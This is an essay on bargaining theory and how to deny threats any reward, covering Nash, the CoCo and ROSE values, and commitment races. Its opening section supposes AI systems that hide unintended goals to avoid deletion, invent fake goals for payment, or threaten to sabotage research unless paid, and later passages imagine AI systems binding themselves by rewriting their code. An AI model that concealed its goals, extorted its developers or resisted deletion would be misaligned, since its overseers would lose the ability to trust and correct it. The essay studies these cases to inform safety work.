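A recent proposal in AI safety is that developers should make binding offers to AI systems that may have unintended goals. For example, a developer might promise to spend $1 million on something a system wants if it reveals such a goal and helps researchers study it. A threat to delete any system found to have unwanted goals would work badly here, because it would give a system with such goals a reason to hide them. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest make the same point about people, who want to be checked if they expect a reward for complying but not if they expect a penalty for a violation.

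The offer faces two of the problems that rewards for clean firms do. First, a system with no hidden goals might invent one to get the money, as the owners of idle workshops did, so the developer should pay only for claims it can verify. Second, the developer acts last. Once the system has confessed, the developer could save $1 million by breaking its promise, and the system probably couldn't sue. The developer could deposit the money with an independent trustee in advance, which would give a system that understood the arrangement more reason to believe the promise.

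Developers would also have to avoid rewarding threats. If a system threatened to sabotage their research unless they paid it, paying would teach it and similar systems that threats work. Offering the most money to the systems that could do the most damage would also give systems a reason to become dangerous. A developer could reduce this risk by deciding, before any system makes a demand, what it will pay for honest information.

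The developer's own promise not to delete the system if it confesses could also be a threat. If the developer would otherwise have kept the system running, the promise is a threat to delete it. If the developer was going to delete the system anyway, the promise is an offer relative to what would normally have happened. It might still be a threat by Nozick's moral baseline, but only if deleting the system would wrong the system.

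## Whether bargaining can be freed of threats

To use Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, an agent has to know what the other side would get from a fair deal. When Alice demands $1,000 not to destroy Bob's $10,000, her fair share of his money seems obviously to be nothing. But the standard theory of bargaining, which takes account of what each side could do to the other if talks failed, implies that Bob should pay her $4,750. If he believed that, he would pay the $1,000 every time and think he had done well. An agent who doesn't want to reward threats therefore needs an account of fairness in which making a threat doesn't increase the threatener's fair share.

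### How threats enter the standard theory

The theory goes back to John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In Nash's model, each player first chooses what to do if the talks fail, and tells the other. Both then state how much they want. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both have to carry out their fallback plans. Nash calls these plans threats, although a player might have carried out some of them anyway.

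Suppose the players can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount. Nash's solution then shares the gain from agreement equally. If the best joint total is *T*, and failure would leave the players with *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first player gets

*d*₁ + (*T* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *T*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

She can't change *T*, so she chooses the plan that makes *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible. Taking a dollar off the other player's fallback helps her as much as adding a dollar to her own. The other player reasons the same way, so each prepares for failure partly by looking for ways to hurt the other.

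In an earlier version of the paper, Nash (1950) also derives this solution without modelling negotiation, from a list of general properties that only one solution has. The weak point of the negotiation model is its assumption that players must carry out their threats even when doing so hurts them. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to repeated games in which players can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

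### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a simple formula, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, for two players who can pay each other. Each player gets half of the best joint total, plus or minus half the value of a contest in which one player tries to maximise the difference between their payoffs and the other tries to minimise it. The contest is hypothetical and is used only to settle how much one player pays the other.

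In one example, Carol and Dan sell hot dogs. Carol makes $1 on each hot dog, and Dan makes $2. Each can go to the airport, where there are 40 customers, or the beach, where there are 100. If they go to the same place, they each get half the customers.

| Carol goes to | Dan goes to | Carol earns | Dan earns | Total | Carol minus Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | $20 | $40 | $60 | −$20 |
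| Airport | Beach | $40 | $200 | $240 | −$160 |
| Beach | Airport | $100 | $80 | $180 | $20 |
| Beach | Beach | $50 | $100 | $150 | −$50 |

The best total is $240. In the contest, both go to the beach and the difference is −$50. Carol therefore gets $120 − $25 = $95 and Dan gets $145. In practice she goes to the airport, earns $40, and receives $55 from Dan.

Neither of them is making a threat in the narrower sense. Each earns more at the beach wherever the other goes, so each would go there anyway if the talks failed. A problem arises when a player's best way to win the contest is to do something they would otherwise have no reason to do.

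### A button that nobody presses

Suppose Alice and Bob can earn $5 each by working together, and nothing if they work separately. The CoCo value is $5 each. Now give Alice a button that costs her nothing and destroys $10 worth of Bob's utility. The best joint total is still $10, but she wins the contest by $10. She therefore gets half the total plus half her winning margin, $5 + $5 = $10, and Bob gets nothing, even though she never presses the button. If the button could destroy $20, she would get $15, and Bob would have to give her everything he had earned plus $5 of his savings.

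If pressing the button costs something, the formula subtracts that cost from the damage. Alice's original button costs $500 and destroys $10,000, so she wins the contest by $9,500, and Bob is supposed to pay her half of that, $4,750. A threat that would cost her more than it cost him would earn her nothing. Kalai and Kalai consider this a strength of their formula. A popular alternative compares what each player could guarantee alone, and gives a player the same reward for a threat she can carry out for free as for one that would ruin her.

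The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways of hurting each other, because someone who acquires a way to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 for not using it. The objection appears in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of the *Unifying Bargaining* series of posts.

One reader of the series doubted that this was a real problem, arguing that the result looks ugly to us partly because we care about other people. If Alice cared about Bob, pressing the button would hurt her too, so her threat would be weaker. The reader also argued that morality is an agreement people have already reached, and that the result looks ugly because we don't want to reopen it. This may explain our reaction, but if Alice doesn't care about Bob, she still has the same reason to build the button.

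### Which condition to give up

Kalai and Kalai prove that when both players know all the payoffs, only the CoCo value satisfies five conditions:

1. The players achieve the largest possible joint total.
2. If a player receives a fixed bonus whatever happens, that player's share rises by the bonus and the other's stays the same.
3. A player never loses by having more options.
4. A player who would come out ahead in every outcome gets at least as much as the other.
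5. An option that only duplicates a mixture of existing options makes no difference.

Anyone who rejects the CoCo value has to reject at least one of these. Diffractor rejects the third. In Chicken, for example, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does worse if she gets one, because her opponent will then expect her to swerve sometimes.

The proof shows why this condition allows threats to affect the division. It starts with a game where Alice can make only her most threatening move. If she would then do better than Bob however he responded, the fourth condition gives her at least as much as him. By the third condition, getting her other options back can't leave her worse off. The second condition extends the argument to games where the players don't start equal. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and the CoCo value is the only division that gives both players at least what they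 are guaranteed. Diffractor's reply again depends on the distinction between a warning and a threat. Bob might pay a great deal to someone who had no choice about firing the button, but that is no reason to pay someone who could leave it alone.

### Starting from a different fallback

Gauthier requires bargainers to start from a baseline that respects what he calls the Lockean proviso, rather than from the point at which everyone does their worst to everyone else. Roughly, nobody may make others worse off than they would have been with no interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off himself. If Bob had never met Alice, he would have earned nothing from their work, but he wouldn't have lost $10 either. Her button therefore doesn't affect the baseline, and they get $5 each.

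Most people would probably agree with this. But Gauthier wants to justify morality to people who care only about themselves, and it is hard to see why Alice should accept his baseline if she is one of them. His answer is that others will refuse to cooperate with people who don't accept it. But refusing costs Bob $5 and may provoke Alice into destroying another $10. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about whether someone in Bob's position should ignore the threat and refuse anyway. The proviso also does little for people whose cooperation nobody needs.

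In Diffractor's first repair, the fallback is what the players would do if each did the best for themselves given what the other was doing, and they share the gains over that outcome. This doesn't require a moral baseline. Carol and Dan would both go to the beach, so they still get $95 and $145. If Alice's button costs her a cent to press, she wouldn't press it after the talks had failed, so she and Bob get $5 each. The repair uses this fallback because each player would actually carry it out if the other broke off the talks.

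If there are several such fallbacks, the players have to bargain over which to use. In Chicken, each driver wants the fallback where the other swerves. Small changes in payoffs can also have large effects. If pressing the button gave Alice a cent's worth of pleasure instead of costing her a cent, she would press it after talks failed, and her share would rise from $5 to slightly over $10.

Readers further objected that Alice could gain by changing her preferences before the bargaining started. They also argued that an agent that chooses its policies in advance, as in logical decision theory, might actually press a button that harmed its own interests if being the kind of agent that pressed it benefited it enough. Failed talks would then not lead to the harmless fallback.

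### The ROSE value when only one player acts

Diffractor's second repair is the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It is easiest to understand when Bob chooses what to do and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob can spend Saturday on a job of his own, which earns him $40 and Alice nothing, or on a shared order, which earns them $30 each. The shared order earns more in total, but Bob would lose $10 by choosing it. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays him $10.01 to work on the order, which leaves him with about $40 and her with about $20. In cases like this, Bob gets the most he could have earned without her payment, and Alice gets the rest.

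Under the CoCo value, Alice would get $10 and Bob $50. If Bob could also break $30 worth of Alice's windows on the way to his own job, he would get $65 and she would lose $5. The ROSE value would stay the same, because breaking windows earns Bob nothing.

For games like this one, Diffractor proves that no other solution satisfies five conditions. Players must get at least what they can guarantee for themselves, and they must not waste money. Duplicate options must make no difference, having more options must never leave Bob worse off, and free ways of destroying utility must not affect the result. With the numbers above, the proof goes as follows.

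1. Suppose Bob can choose only between the shared order and a special option that gives Alice $20 and him $40. Alice gets at least $20 whatever he does, Bob can guarantee himself $40, and there is only $60 to share. So they must get $20 and $40.
2. Give Bob free buttons that destroy his own utility or Alice's. By assumption, nothing changes.
3. Give Bob his own job as a third option. He could already have produced the same result by taking the special option and destroying Alice's $20, so nothing changes.
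4. Take away the buttons and the special option, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than $40. He can still earn $40 at his own job, so he can't get less. Alice gets the other $20.

The proof covers only games in which one player acts. Diffractor later found a version for two active players, but it needs less obvious assumptions, and Diffractor isn't fully satisfied with them. The one-player proof also assumes that Bob never loses by having more options, an assumption Diffractor rejected for games in general. It is easier to accept here because Alice has no moves for his extra options to affect.

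### Initiative games

When both players can act, Diffractor imagines two versions of the game, each with a different player moving first, and averages the results. The player who moves first has the "initiative". If Carol has it, the hot-dog game goes like this.

1. Carol picks a place, expecting Dan to respond with whatever earns him most.
2. If she picks the beach, Dan can earn $100 by joining her. They would make $180 altogether if he went to the airport, so she can pay him enough to bring him up to $100 and keep $80. If she picked the airport, the total would be $240, but Dan could earn $200 without her help, so she could keep only $40. She picks the beach.
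3. Dan then proposes something better. Carol goes to the airport, he goes to the beach, and he makes sure that she still gets her $80. He keeps the other $160.

If Dan has the initiative, he picks the beach. Carol could earn $50 by joining him, so he pays her enough to bring her total at the airport to $50 and keeps $190. On average, Carol gets $65 and Dan gets $175.

Carol does $30 worse than under the CoCo value, so a solution that resists threats doesn't necessarily favour the weaker side. Carol and Dan together gain $90 by not both going to the beach. Dan gets all of it when he has the initiative, but Carol gets only $30 of it when she does.

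Another way to reach the same figures is to suppose that each player thinks the result of having the initiative themselves is fair, and stops the other from getting more than that result gives them, much as in Yudkowsky's acceptance rule. Carol would hold Dan to $160, and he would hold her to $50. That would waste $30, and splitting it equally instead gives Carol $65 and Dan $175.

In both initiative games, the second player does what is best for himself once the first has moved. A cleverer second player could announce in advance how he would respond to each move, and a cleverer first player could announce how she would respond to such announcements. Diffractor thinks that at these higher levels everybody ends up saying "I'll hurt you unless you give in", and therefore considers only the first level. This excludes threats by assumption, and agents who can make commitments may still use the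 higher levels.

### Why the button no longer pays

Diffractor proves that giving players free buttons to destroy each other's utility leaves everyone's ROSE value unchanged, even if one player has a very powerful button and the others have none. If Alice moves first, she can keep the best joint total after her move, minus the most Bob could then get for himself. If she presses a button that costs Bob $10, both figures fall by $10 and the difference stays the same. Alice and Bob therefore get $5 each, with or without the button.

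The result also doesn't jump when preferences change slightly. If Alice enjoys pressing the button as much as she would enjoy an extra dollar, she gets $6 and Bob gets $4. She is then giving a warning, since she would press it anyway, and Bob pays her what she gives up by not pressing it. The damage she could do to him still doesn't affect how much he pays.

### Larger groups

The Shapley value is a common way to divide the money among more than two players. Each player's share is the amount they add to the group's total when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time. What a group can earn may depend on what everyone else does to it, so threats matter here too. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every set of players chooses a joint threat, and a rule closely related to the Shapley value then determines each player's share.

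Diffractor first tried treating each group and its opponents as two large players, working out the ROSE value between them, and using the results to calculate Shapley values. This can leave a player with less than her maximin value, the most she can guarantee whatever the others do. In Diffractor's example, the residents of a house live with a bomb that counts as a player. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, and an explosion would destroy everything the residents value. They could prevent the explosion with a dollar. But whichever side the bomb joins has to pay that dollar, so nobody wants it, and its share is only slightly above −1. The bomb therefore explodes, since that guarantees it 0.

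The replacement puts all the players in a random order of initiative. Each player in turn extracts what they can from those who come later, and their ROSE value is the average of what they get over all the orders. Every player then gets at least their maximin value, and the result about destruction buttons still holds. However, you can't work out what a group deserves by treating it as a single player, which makes the calculations much longer. The four-player calculations were so complicated that Diffractor got them wrong at first.

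### When the players can't pay each other

Without money, there is no common unit for adding up the players' payoffs. Diffractor chooses an exchange rate between their utilities and works out the ROSE value as if they could trade at that rate. If the players can actually achieve that value, the outcome is called a ROSE point. Some bargaining problems have three ROSE points, so the players must bargain over which one to choose. Diffractor suggests settling that in the same way, and expects each round to leave less to disagree about. There is no complete proof that every game has a ROSE point.

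ROSE points do have attractive properties. Suppose two people reach an agreement and then learn that failing to agree would have left one of them much worse off than they had thought. The agreement stays the same, unless the old disagreement point had stopped the other person from asking for more. It is also at least as good for both people as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite of the outcomes the loser wouldn't walk away from. Nash's solution doesn't guarantee this.

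### Broken sprinklers and unsold bread

Kalai and Kalai defend the condition that Diffractor rejects with an example about two neighbours who share a lawn. If only one of them waters it, that neighbour gains $1 overall and the other gains $5. If both water it or neither does, nobody gains. When both sprinklers work, each neighbour should get $3. Without the condition, a neighbour whose sprinkler breaks might get $5, so each would want to break their own sprinkler first. The CoCo value is $3 each even after a sprinkler breaks.

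The ROSE value removes the reason to build weapons but leaves a reason to disable oneself, like the driver who throws out her steering wheel, because it gives $5 to the neighbour with the broken sprinkler. One defence is to apply the ROSE value to the situation before anything broke, when breaking a sprinkler was only one way of not watering the lawn. But the neighbours would then have to know whether the sprinkler broke by accident.

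A reader of Diffractor's posts found a problem with how the ROSE value handles ordinary trade. A baker has a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. If it is worth $5 to her, the CoCo value gives him $2.50, but the ROSE value gives him only a cent, because he gains nothing by throwing it away. If he called her before buying $1 worth of ingredients, she would still pay him only $1.01. The ROSE value treats the baker's refusal to part with the loaf the same way as Alice's button, although he takes nothing from her that she already had.

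He could solve this by putting the loaf in a vending machine. If he has the initiative, he sets the price just under $5, and Alice is better off paying it. If she has the initiative, he gets a cent. On average he makes about $2.50. The machine helps because it gives her the loaf only if she pays, whereas a destruction button does the same damage whatever the other player does.

### Threats that depend on the response

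Diffractor points out that real threats can also depend on the response. In the example of Bob's Saturday, suppose Alice acquires a device that can destroy $50 of his utility. Alice's share comes first.

| Alice's device | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10, $50 | $20, $40 |
| Destroys $50 whatever Bob does | $35, $25 | $20, $40 |
| Destroys $50 unless Bob works on the shared order | $30, $30 | $25, $35 |

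If Alice has the last device and the initiative, she no longer has to compensate Bob for giving up his own job, so she gets $30 instead of $20. Without the initiative she still gets $20, so her average is $25. A device that destroyed $5,000 would earn her no more. Diffractor concludes that conditional threats are still profitable, but that the profit depends on what the threatener can get the other side to do, not on how severe the threat is.

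This limit depends on what counts as a move. Diffractor lets players pay each other but doesn't count the payments as moves, so a device can't respond to them. The vending machine does respond to a payment, and so could a device that destroys Bob's $10,000 unless he pays Alice. She could then get nearly $10,000 from him if she had the initiative and nothing if she didn't, so her ROSE value would be about $5,000. The CoCo value gives the same amount for a free button that destroys $10,000, so she would again earn 50 cents for every dollar of damage she could threaten.

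The ROSE formula treats the baker's machine and Alice's device alike because each gives the other person a reason to pay. To tell them apart, we need to know that Alice keeps what she already had if she doesn't buy the loaf, while Bob loses his savings if he doesn't pay. Gauthier's baseline supplies this information, but self-interested agents may not agree to use it.

### Later work

Economists have studied bargaining with threats much more thoroughly than attempts to do without them. Nash's 1953 paper and the one by Abreu and Pearce appeared in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, and Kalai and Kalai published theirs in a journal in 2013. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025), also peer-reviewed, splits bargaining problems into cooperative and competitive parts, much as Kalai and Kalai do, to support Nash's bargaining solution.

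A working paper by Ray and Vohra (2024) comes closer to what supporters of the principle want. Groups within a larger group can threaten to act on their own, which limits the possible agreements. But unlike disagreement points, these threats are not subtracted from the players' payoffs before the division. A group that could get $3 by itself must receive at least $3, but if it already receives more than that, a slightly better alternative wouldn't increase its share. This rule limits the influence of threats to leave, which are a different problem from threats to destroy.

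The ROSE value has had no comparable scrutiny. Diffractor published it on a forum, and it doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed. In a later comment, Diffractor proposed a stronger solution, found that it was also vulnerable to conditional threats, and then reported another that provably rules them out, though much work remained. No full account of that solution seems to have appeared. Testing it on the baker and the extortionist would be useful, because a solution that paid neither would stop the threats but leave the baker with no reason to bake.

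## What happens when others threaten anyway

A bargaining solution that gives threats no reward protects an agent only if the other side accepts it. An opponent may instead have bound itself, long before the two met, to demand more than its share whatever the consequences. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something they both want. Checking what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and the two demands cannot both be met.

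This is the commitment race that Kokotajlo described. Its outcome depends on the order in which each agent learns things, which may differ from chronological order. If an agent learns that its opponent will demand 60% regardless, its best response is to settle for 40%, so an agent that commits to 60% before learning anything may find that its opponent settles for 40%. Each agent therefore has a reason to stop thinking early. They would all be better off if everyone thought for longer, since hasty commitments are more likely to be bad, but the agent that thinks longest is the most likely to give way.

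### Ways out of the race

A commitment is useless if the other side doesn't know about it, so one reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested refusing to look at what others have committed to. If a driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, his opponent gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment. The driver has bound himself to act on what he already believed, and he hopes his opponent will see this and adapt. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to swerve, they will crash.

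*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on a similar idea, that an advanced AI system could resist its opponents' influence by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments, such as two sides demanding 52% each, from escalating into disaster.

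Agents could also make their commitments conditional, for example by resolving to retaliate against bullies with certain exceptions. But choosing the exceptions brings back the original problem. An agent may realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it resolves, and add an exception for them, which gives others an incentive to become that kind of opponent.

Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period for every commitment. When the period ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others decide. Two systems that had both demanded 60% could then back down before doing any harm. However, the decisions to confirm could start new races, and the waiting period does nothing about agents who never agreed to it. An opponent who wants to prevent second thoughts can also make an offer that expires unless it is accepted on the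 spot, as some salesmen do, leaving the other party with only the policies it prepared in advance.

### The symmetry objection

Baumann found that even perfect prediction doesn't determine whether Alice adapts to Bob or Bob adapts to Alice. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out that both can reason in the same way. Bob disregards Alice's reasons for making a threat so that she will adapt to him, but she has just as much reason to threaten him however he will respond, so that he will adapt to her.

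The table uses Alice's $500 button, Bob's $10,000 and her demand for $1,000. It assumes that if both are willing to adapt, there is an even chance that Bob pays. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob refuses whatever Alice does | Bob adapts to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens whatever Bob does | −$500, −$10,000 | $1,000, −$1,000 |
| Alice adapts to Bob | $0, $0 | $500, −$500 on average |

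This is another game of Chicken. Alice and Bob each do best to hold firm if the other adapts, and to adapt if the other holds firm. Anyone who argues that Bob should hold firm because Alice will then adapt is assuming that Alice, rather than Bob, will adapt.

The best choice for each depends on what they expect the other to do. Bob should hold firm if he thinks the chance that Alice has committed herself is below about 5%. Alice should commit herself if she thinks Bob is more than 50% likely to adapt. Both could easily hold these beliefs at once, in which case Bob would lose everything and Alice would lose $500, even though each made the better bet by their own estimates.

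DiGiovanni makes the same point about fair splits. An agent might make a modest demand because it sees that others have committed to refusing high ones, but an agent that commits to a high demand can equally expect others to see that and make modest demands. DiGiovanni argues that a fair policy would be as safe as Yudkowsky suggests only if the two sides' decisions were linked so closely that an agent demanding more than its share could infer that its opponent was doing so too. This seems doubtful, because even agents that follow the same decision theory have to use approximations to apply it, and they are unlikely to use the same ones unless they are copies of each other.

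The objection also applies to ideas of fairness. Another participant in the discussion imagined an opponent in the ultimatum game who finds out which split the responder considers fair, and punishes her more the further it is from the split he considers fair. Suppose he thinks $7 is his fair share, and costs her $1.50 for every dollar by which she would give him less. If she keeps to an equal split, she gets $5 but loses $3 to his punishment, which leaves her with $2. If she adopts his idea of fairness, she gets $3 and isn't punished. Her refusals and his punishments both give the other player a reason to act on a standard of fairness they don't share.

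A supporter of the principle can condemn a threatener's punishments because they are pessimising, but that doesn't settle whether she should give in.

### Whether able agents would behave like this

Yudkowsky denied that very capable agents would play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets $9. He expected them to behave so that neither had a reason to try to out-think the other, as long as both were above some minimum level of ability. Against an opponent foolish enough to play such a game, he would refuse anything under $9, no matter how sophisticated the opponent's reasoning became.

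The participant who had raised the objection accepted that capable agents might behave like this, but asked why most of them would. Not wanting to reward agents for out-thinking others is itself an idea of fairness, and other agents may not share it. An agent might start out believing that most others were simulating it and adapting to whatever it did, which would give it good reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky's answer also has a drawback, because two agents that each refuse anything under $9 get nothing.

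Kokotajlo agreed with nearly everything Yudkowsky said about rational agents. He thought truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he worried about the AI systems people will actually build. Experts asked to define rationality will usually describe one of the standard theories that lead to commitment races. Developers might build such a theory into a system, or the system might pick it up early in its development, as people pick up ideas from those around them. The theory would also serve it well in many situations that don't involve threats. By the time the system could adopt something better, it might already be caught up in a race.

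Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubted that there is a good solution even in principle. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation, so becoming updateless means making many commitments at once. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and knew of others who had got stuck at roughly the same point. Dai thought it plausible that even the best agents would try to win commitment races by being as clever as they could, or would mix racing with trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky was replying to Dai when he admitted he had no full solution.

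DiGiovanni, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, questioned the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the example that had first made Yudkowsky optimistic. There are many ways to avoid mutual betrayal, and some are much better for one player than the other. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual betrayal gives each 1, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, one could insist that the other always cooperate while it betrays at random 65% of the time. It would average 4.3 points and the other player 1.05, slightly more than mutual betrayal would give. In a game this symmetrical, most agents would probably settle on mutual cooperation. But when the players' positions differ, several divisions may seem equally natural, and the players have to choose their programs before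 they know which one the other has in mind.

### What it costs to refuse alone

Kokotajlo suggested building an agent with a nearly absolute rule against being exploited, which it would apply to every plan it considered. A critic replied that such a rule works only if would-be exploiters adapt to it. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, just as nobody can exploit a rock. Others can still hurt such an agent. The critic agreed, and added that an opponent who carries out a useless threat isn't necessarily stupid, because it may have made a commitment that was a good bet at the time.

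Whether Bob does better by always refusing threats depends on how many people would threaten him anyway. Suppose a share *s* of the people he meets have bound themselves to threaten everyone and to carry out every threat that fails. The rest can tell who would pay, and threaten only those people. Bob loses *D* if he gives in to a threat and *L* if the other person carries it out. If he is known to pay, everybody threatens him and he loses *D* per meeting. If he always refuses, only the first group threatens him, and he loses an average of *sL* per meeting. Refusing is therefore better if *s* is less than *D*/*L*, which is 10% for a demand of $1,000 and a loss of $10,000.

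The table shows Bob's average loss per meeting under each of these policies and under Yudkowsky's rule, which has Bob give in to Alice's threat slightly less than a third of the time.

| Share who threaten regardless | Always pay | Always refuse | Yudkowsky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $200 | $140 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $500 | $350 |
| 12% | $1,000 | $1,200 | $840 |
| 25% | $1,000 | $2,500 | $1,750 |

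The rule is better than always refusing, and it remains better than paying until about one person in seven threatens regardless.

These figures overstate the case for refusing, because they assume that everyone Bob meets would threaten him if he were known to pay, and most people wouldn't. If *t* is the share who would threaten him only if he paid, paying costs (*s* + *t*)*D* and refusing costs *sL*. Refusing is better only if *t*/*s* is greater than *L*/*D* − 1, which is 9 in this example. So if 10 people in 1,000 have bound themselves to threaten everyone, Bob's refusals have to deter more than 90 others. If they deter only 50, refusing costs him $100,000 in total and paying costs him $60,000.

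A threatener can make refusal even less attractive by asking for less. If the demand is $100, refusing is better for Bob only if his policy deters more than 99 threats for each one carried out. But threatening everyone would then be worthwhile only if more than five people in six paid, because each failure still costs the threatener $500.

Bob alone can do little to change *s*. As long as more than a third of targets pay a $1,000 demand, people who threaten everybody will make money even after the cost of occasional refusals. If most targets refused, binding oneself to make threats would lose money and fewer people would do it, but those who had already bound themselves would carry on. Refusal therefore mostly benefits people who arrive after it has become common.

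The principle doesn't oblige Bob to refuse, since it restricts what he does to other people and paying a ransom hurts only him. It also lets him take away Alice's button. He gives up only the option of hurting her because she would hate it, which would be useless once she had committed herself. The prospect of being hurt might have stopped her from committing, which is why supporters of deterrence want to keep the option. But a commitment to retaliate is itself part of the commitment race. Kokotajlo's two warring AI systems had committed themselves only to punishing bullies, but one used Nash's solution to define a reasonable demand and the other used a rival solution.

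### Stones and messengers

If capable agents refuse threats from anyone who might have predicted them, a threatener may do better by appearing unable to predict anything. In the extreme case, the opponent is a stone with "Threat" written on it. Samin proposes treating the stone like any other threatener, even though its behaviour doesn't depend on yours. If people know that you give in to stones, they will use more of them to threaten you.

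A reader objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her car. She should also swerve for a charging animal too stupid to model her thoughts. But if she swerves for both, other agents have a reason to resemble them.

Samin replied that it depends on how the boulder got there. If it broke off a cliff, nobody sent it to influence her, so it isn't a threat and she should swerve. If somebody pushed it because they expected drivers to swerve, she shouldn't. She also shouldn't swerve for an agent that turned itself into something like a boulder because it expected some agents to give way, even if it never considered her in particular. As with the agent that acquires a taste for harm, the test is whether the boulder would be there if nobody could be influenced by it.

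In ordinary life, people who make threats more often send someone who can't negotiate than make themselves unable to back down. Another reader gave the example of customer service staff whose job is to turn away complaining customers with nothing and never refer them to a manager. Arguing with these staff is pointless because they have no authority to offer anything. The natural response is to treat the company as the opponent, since it chose to give its staff no authority, benefits when customers give up, and can change the policy if customers take their business elsewhere.

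But the driver may not know where the boulder came from. Samin suggests that if some agents can disguise themselves as animals, she could respond to animals at random, fighting back some of the time. With the payoffs from his game of Chicken, swerving for only 97% of boulders would again raise her average loss from 1 to 3.97 per boulder. Cliffs won't drop fewer boulders because of her policy, so the extra loss of 2.97 is wasted unless many of the boulders have senders who notice the policy. When nearly all boulders are natural, she should swerve, even though an occasional sender will get away with it.

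Critics of logical decision theory use a similar example to argue that no way of making decisions is best against everyone. In an ultimatum game, a rock with "$9" painted on it would get $9 from a responder who takes whatever she can get, while a thoughtful player known to be flexible might get $5. Against a responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule, the rock would average slightly less than $5. But some responders might give in only to rocks, and good reasoning would not get $9 from them.

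Defenders can call this test unfair because it rewards a player for being a rock rather than for anything it does. One critic replied that an agent following logical decision theory is itself this kind of opponent, since it treats other players differently depending on how they came to make their demands. If games against such opponents don't count, the theory offers little guidance on how its own followers should deal with each other.

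### What nobody has formalised

A reader asked Samin for a version of logical decision theory from which one could derive his results mathematically. Another reader recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. Samin would be moderately surprised if the theory recommended a better policy than his, but he is guessing what a finished theory would imply.

Part of the difficulty in doing what you would have committed to before the situation arose is specifying how much you would have known. Kokotajlo explains that if the imagined earlier self has too much of your present knowledge, it will know that threats are likely and resolve to give in, so the commitment won't deter anyone. If it has too little, it may make commitments that look foolish in retrospect. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

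Kokotajlo's rule against being exploited would need an exact test for exploitation, which no one has. An opponent could also look for demands that the rule fails to catch. He thinks this might be manageable, since an agent could treat any suspiciously clever offer as exploitation. But an agent that is too suspicious will also turn down good offers. He suspects no simple decision procedure will do as well as a wise person with good tools and plenty of time to think.

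### What might tip the balance

Several differences between threateners and targets favour the target. If their positions were symmetrical, we would have no reason to expect either to prevail. Targets share an interest in refusing and can encourage each other to refuse. A threatener who fails loses something, so only an agent with very little to lose, or very unusual values, would want to bind itself to threaten everyone. Such an agent also wastes resources on fights, and others may join forces against it before it has threatened them. It gives up the freedom to change its mind too, which is most valuable to agents that know they still have a lot to learn.

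Few agents start out as pushovers. People get angry and want revenge when someone murders a member of their family, and this disposition works like a commitment even though nobody chose it. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems will probably have similar defences unless someone deliberately builds them without any. He points out that most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AI systems to establish a similarly stable order after some squabbling. That order would presumably include punishment, so the argument is stronger support for his optimism than for the principle of never pessimising other agents' utility functions.

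Other differences favour the threatener. In the example with the button, Alice needed only an even chance that Bob would adapt, while he needed to be about 95% sure that she hadn't committed herself, because her threat would do her little harm but ruin him. Threateners who can choose their threats usually choose ones like this. Kokotajlo adds several reasons to expect more threats between AI systems than between people. A system might bind itself permanently by altering its own code, and prove to others that it had done so. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain them less, because a single threat could be devastating enough to make later dealings unimportant.

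One participant was less impressed by how people cope with threats. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, heroes in popular films give in to villains, and many people obey empty threats of hell. AI systems that learned from people, or deferred to them, might do no better. They might also face worse demands. Human exploiters who want their victims to work have to keep them alive and fairly content, but an exploiter with advanced technology could demand that its victims build an AI system that serves it and hand over control.

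Another participant thought this would rarely matter, because the harm a bargainer can do limits what you would concede to it. An agent strong enough to do terrible harm could usually take what it wanted without threatening anyone. Threats would then matter mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than making them. Destruction is much easier quite often, as Alice's button shows.

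Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both expect able agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but neither thinks the favourable differences are strong enough to dismiss the problem. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give one reason for hope in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, arguing that agents sufficiently transparent to each other have individual incentives to adopt a fallback that avoids the worst outcomes. The fallback limits the damage from incompatible demands but doesn't decide who should have given way.

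### Preparing AI systems for threats

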